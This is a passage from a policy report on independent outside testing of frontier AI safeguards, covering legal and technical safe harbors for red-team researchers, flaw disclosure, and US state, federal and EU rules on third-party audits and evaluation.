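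Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in a paper that accompanied the letter. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed rules. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it promises not to suspend the researcher's account as punishment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that researchers would have duties in return, such as protecting privacy and avoiding harm to users. The protection would hold even when the research exposed the company to criticism.

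A safe harbor, meaning a promise not to ban testers' accounts, is risky if anyone can claim it, because bans limit how many attempts an attacker gets. It therefore has to be limited to vetted researchers. If the developer does the vetting, it is again choosing its own testers, so universities or other trusted institutions should be able to vouch for researchers. The safe harbor also shouldn't cover publishing the dangerous answers that testers obtain.

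Researchers also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for robust third-party evaluation and flaw disclosure, drawing on how software security handles bugs. Standard reports and a way to send them to every affected developer would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's.

Companies have accepted parts of the 2024 proposal for people they invite. A bug bounty gives its participants permission to attack, and the Frontier Model Forum's draft severity scale could give developers a common way to grade what outsiders report. Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a legal safe harbor into contracts with embedded evaluators. None of these measures protects a virologist with an ordinary account, the kind of person the proposal was mainly meant to help.

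### What the rules require

Most of the new rules on outside scrutiny concern a company's procedures. A developer can satisfy them without letting anyone attack its safeguards.

| Text | What it provides | Does it require an outside safeguard test? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | Signatories pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No, and the pledge is voluntary |
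| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance | Not directly |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A framework for independent verification organizations, and a register of AI auditors | They mainly concern who does the checking |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| EU code of practice | Qualified outside evaluators conduct model evaluations | Yes for signatories, with exceptions |

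The White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", is one page long and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore keep its pledge by hiring an accounting firm to confirm that it has a safety committee.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Each framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess both catastrophic risks and how well its protections work. The auditor checks whether the developer did what it described. If a developer promised to have outsiders attack its classifiers each year and then skipped a year, the audit would reveal it. But the auditor would have little to check if the developer promised outside testing only "as appropriate".

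In its framework, OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Vague promises like this are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores measure companies' written commitments, not what they do, but an Illinois auditor will have to work from those commitments.

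California's two new laws deal more with who checks companies. In the model Fathom developed, the government licenses independent verification organizations, which test whether companies meet safety criteria. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in September, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach as California's older SB 53, which relies on developers to publish their frameworks and follow them.

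The European rules come closest to requiring a safeguard test. The EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators, according to NPR. But developers can show they comply with the Act by following its code of practice, and signatories to the code's safety chapter must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Under the code, model evaluation includes checking whether protections work. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for developers that search properly but can't find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of testers could excuse a company from outside testing.

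### Whether the law should require a test

Voluntary arrangements have produced nearly all the useful findings so far. They can change quickly as models change, and a developer may show more to a tester it trusts than to one it is legally required to accept. But they put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that invites evaluators risks bad publicity and legal trouble over what they find, which it could avoid by refusing them.

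A legal duty would remove that disadvantage and give testers some bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and he wants the law to say how extensive the tests must be. Freedman (2026) argues in a Fortune commentary that other high-stakes industries have independent institutions so that public safety doesn't depend on companies' willingness to disclose. His organization helped draft legislation that would give such institutions a role, so he isn't neutral, but the comparison is fair.

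If the law covers only the largest developers, the shortage of testers is a weaker objection than it looks. Suppose each of the six companies that signed the White House accord released a major model every eleven weeks, which was the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Together they would release about 28 models a year, which would require about 57 tests if each model needs one in biology and one in cybersecurity. A team that spends 20 business days on each test can do about 12 a year, so five teams could handle all 57. The objection is much stronger against a law that covers hundreds of companies or requires a new test after every adjustment to a classifier.

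A badly written duty could also produce lax tests. If developers can choose among licensed testers, they may choose the least demanding one, and Freedman himself worries that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff". Assigning testers to developers, or having the regulator repeat a sample of tests, would reduce this risk.

Government testing avoids the problem of fees. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On November 10 he and Representative Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that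 could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

The NSA's review would focus on what a model can do, though developers would also have to provide information about their safety tests. To be effective, the review would also need to include NSA attacks on the safeguards. The agency also breaks into foreign systems, so it has its own uses for the capabilities it would be judging, and the public would probably see little of what it found. Secrecy is already an issue with the voluntary reviews that President Trump ordered on June 2, which let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH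 AI Framework* (2026) asked him in September to publish the framework for those reviews.

The main bill on private testing is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*) and gives independent verification organizations a central role, a provision OpenAI has told one of the sponsors it supports. The bill's original text would also have barred states from adding substantive obligations on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. In a summary released on November 19, Trahan instead proposed letting states keep stronger protections, but the sponsors had not yet published matching bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu is drafting a separate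 bill on testing and auditing.

Democrats won majorities in November of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in rules for the most advanced models, but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The effect on developers depends largely on which version of the FRONTIER Act survives. Trahan's summary describes a federal law that would add to the requirements of states like Illinois, while the July text could stop other states from requiring as much.
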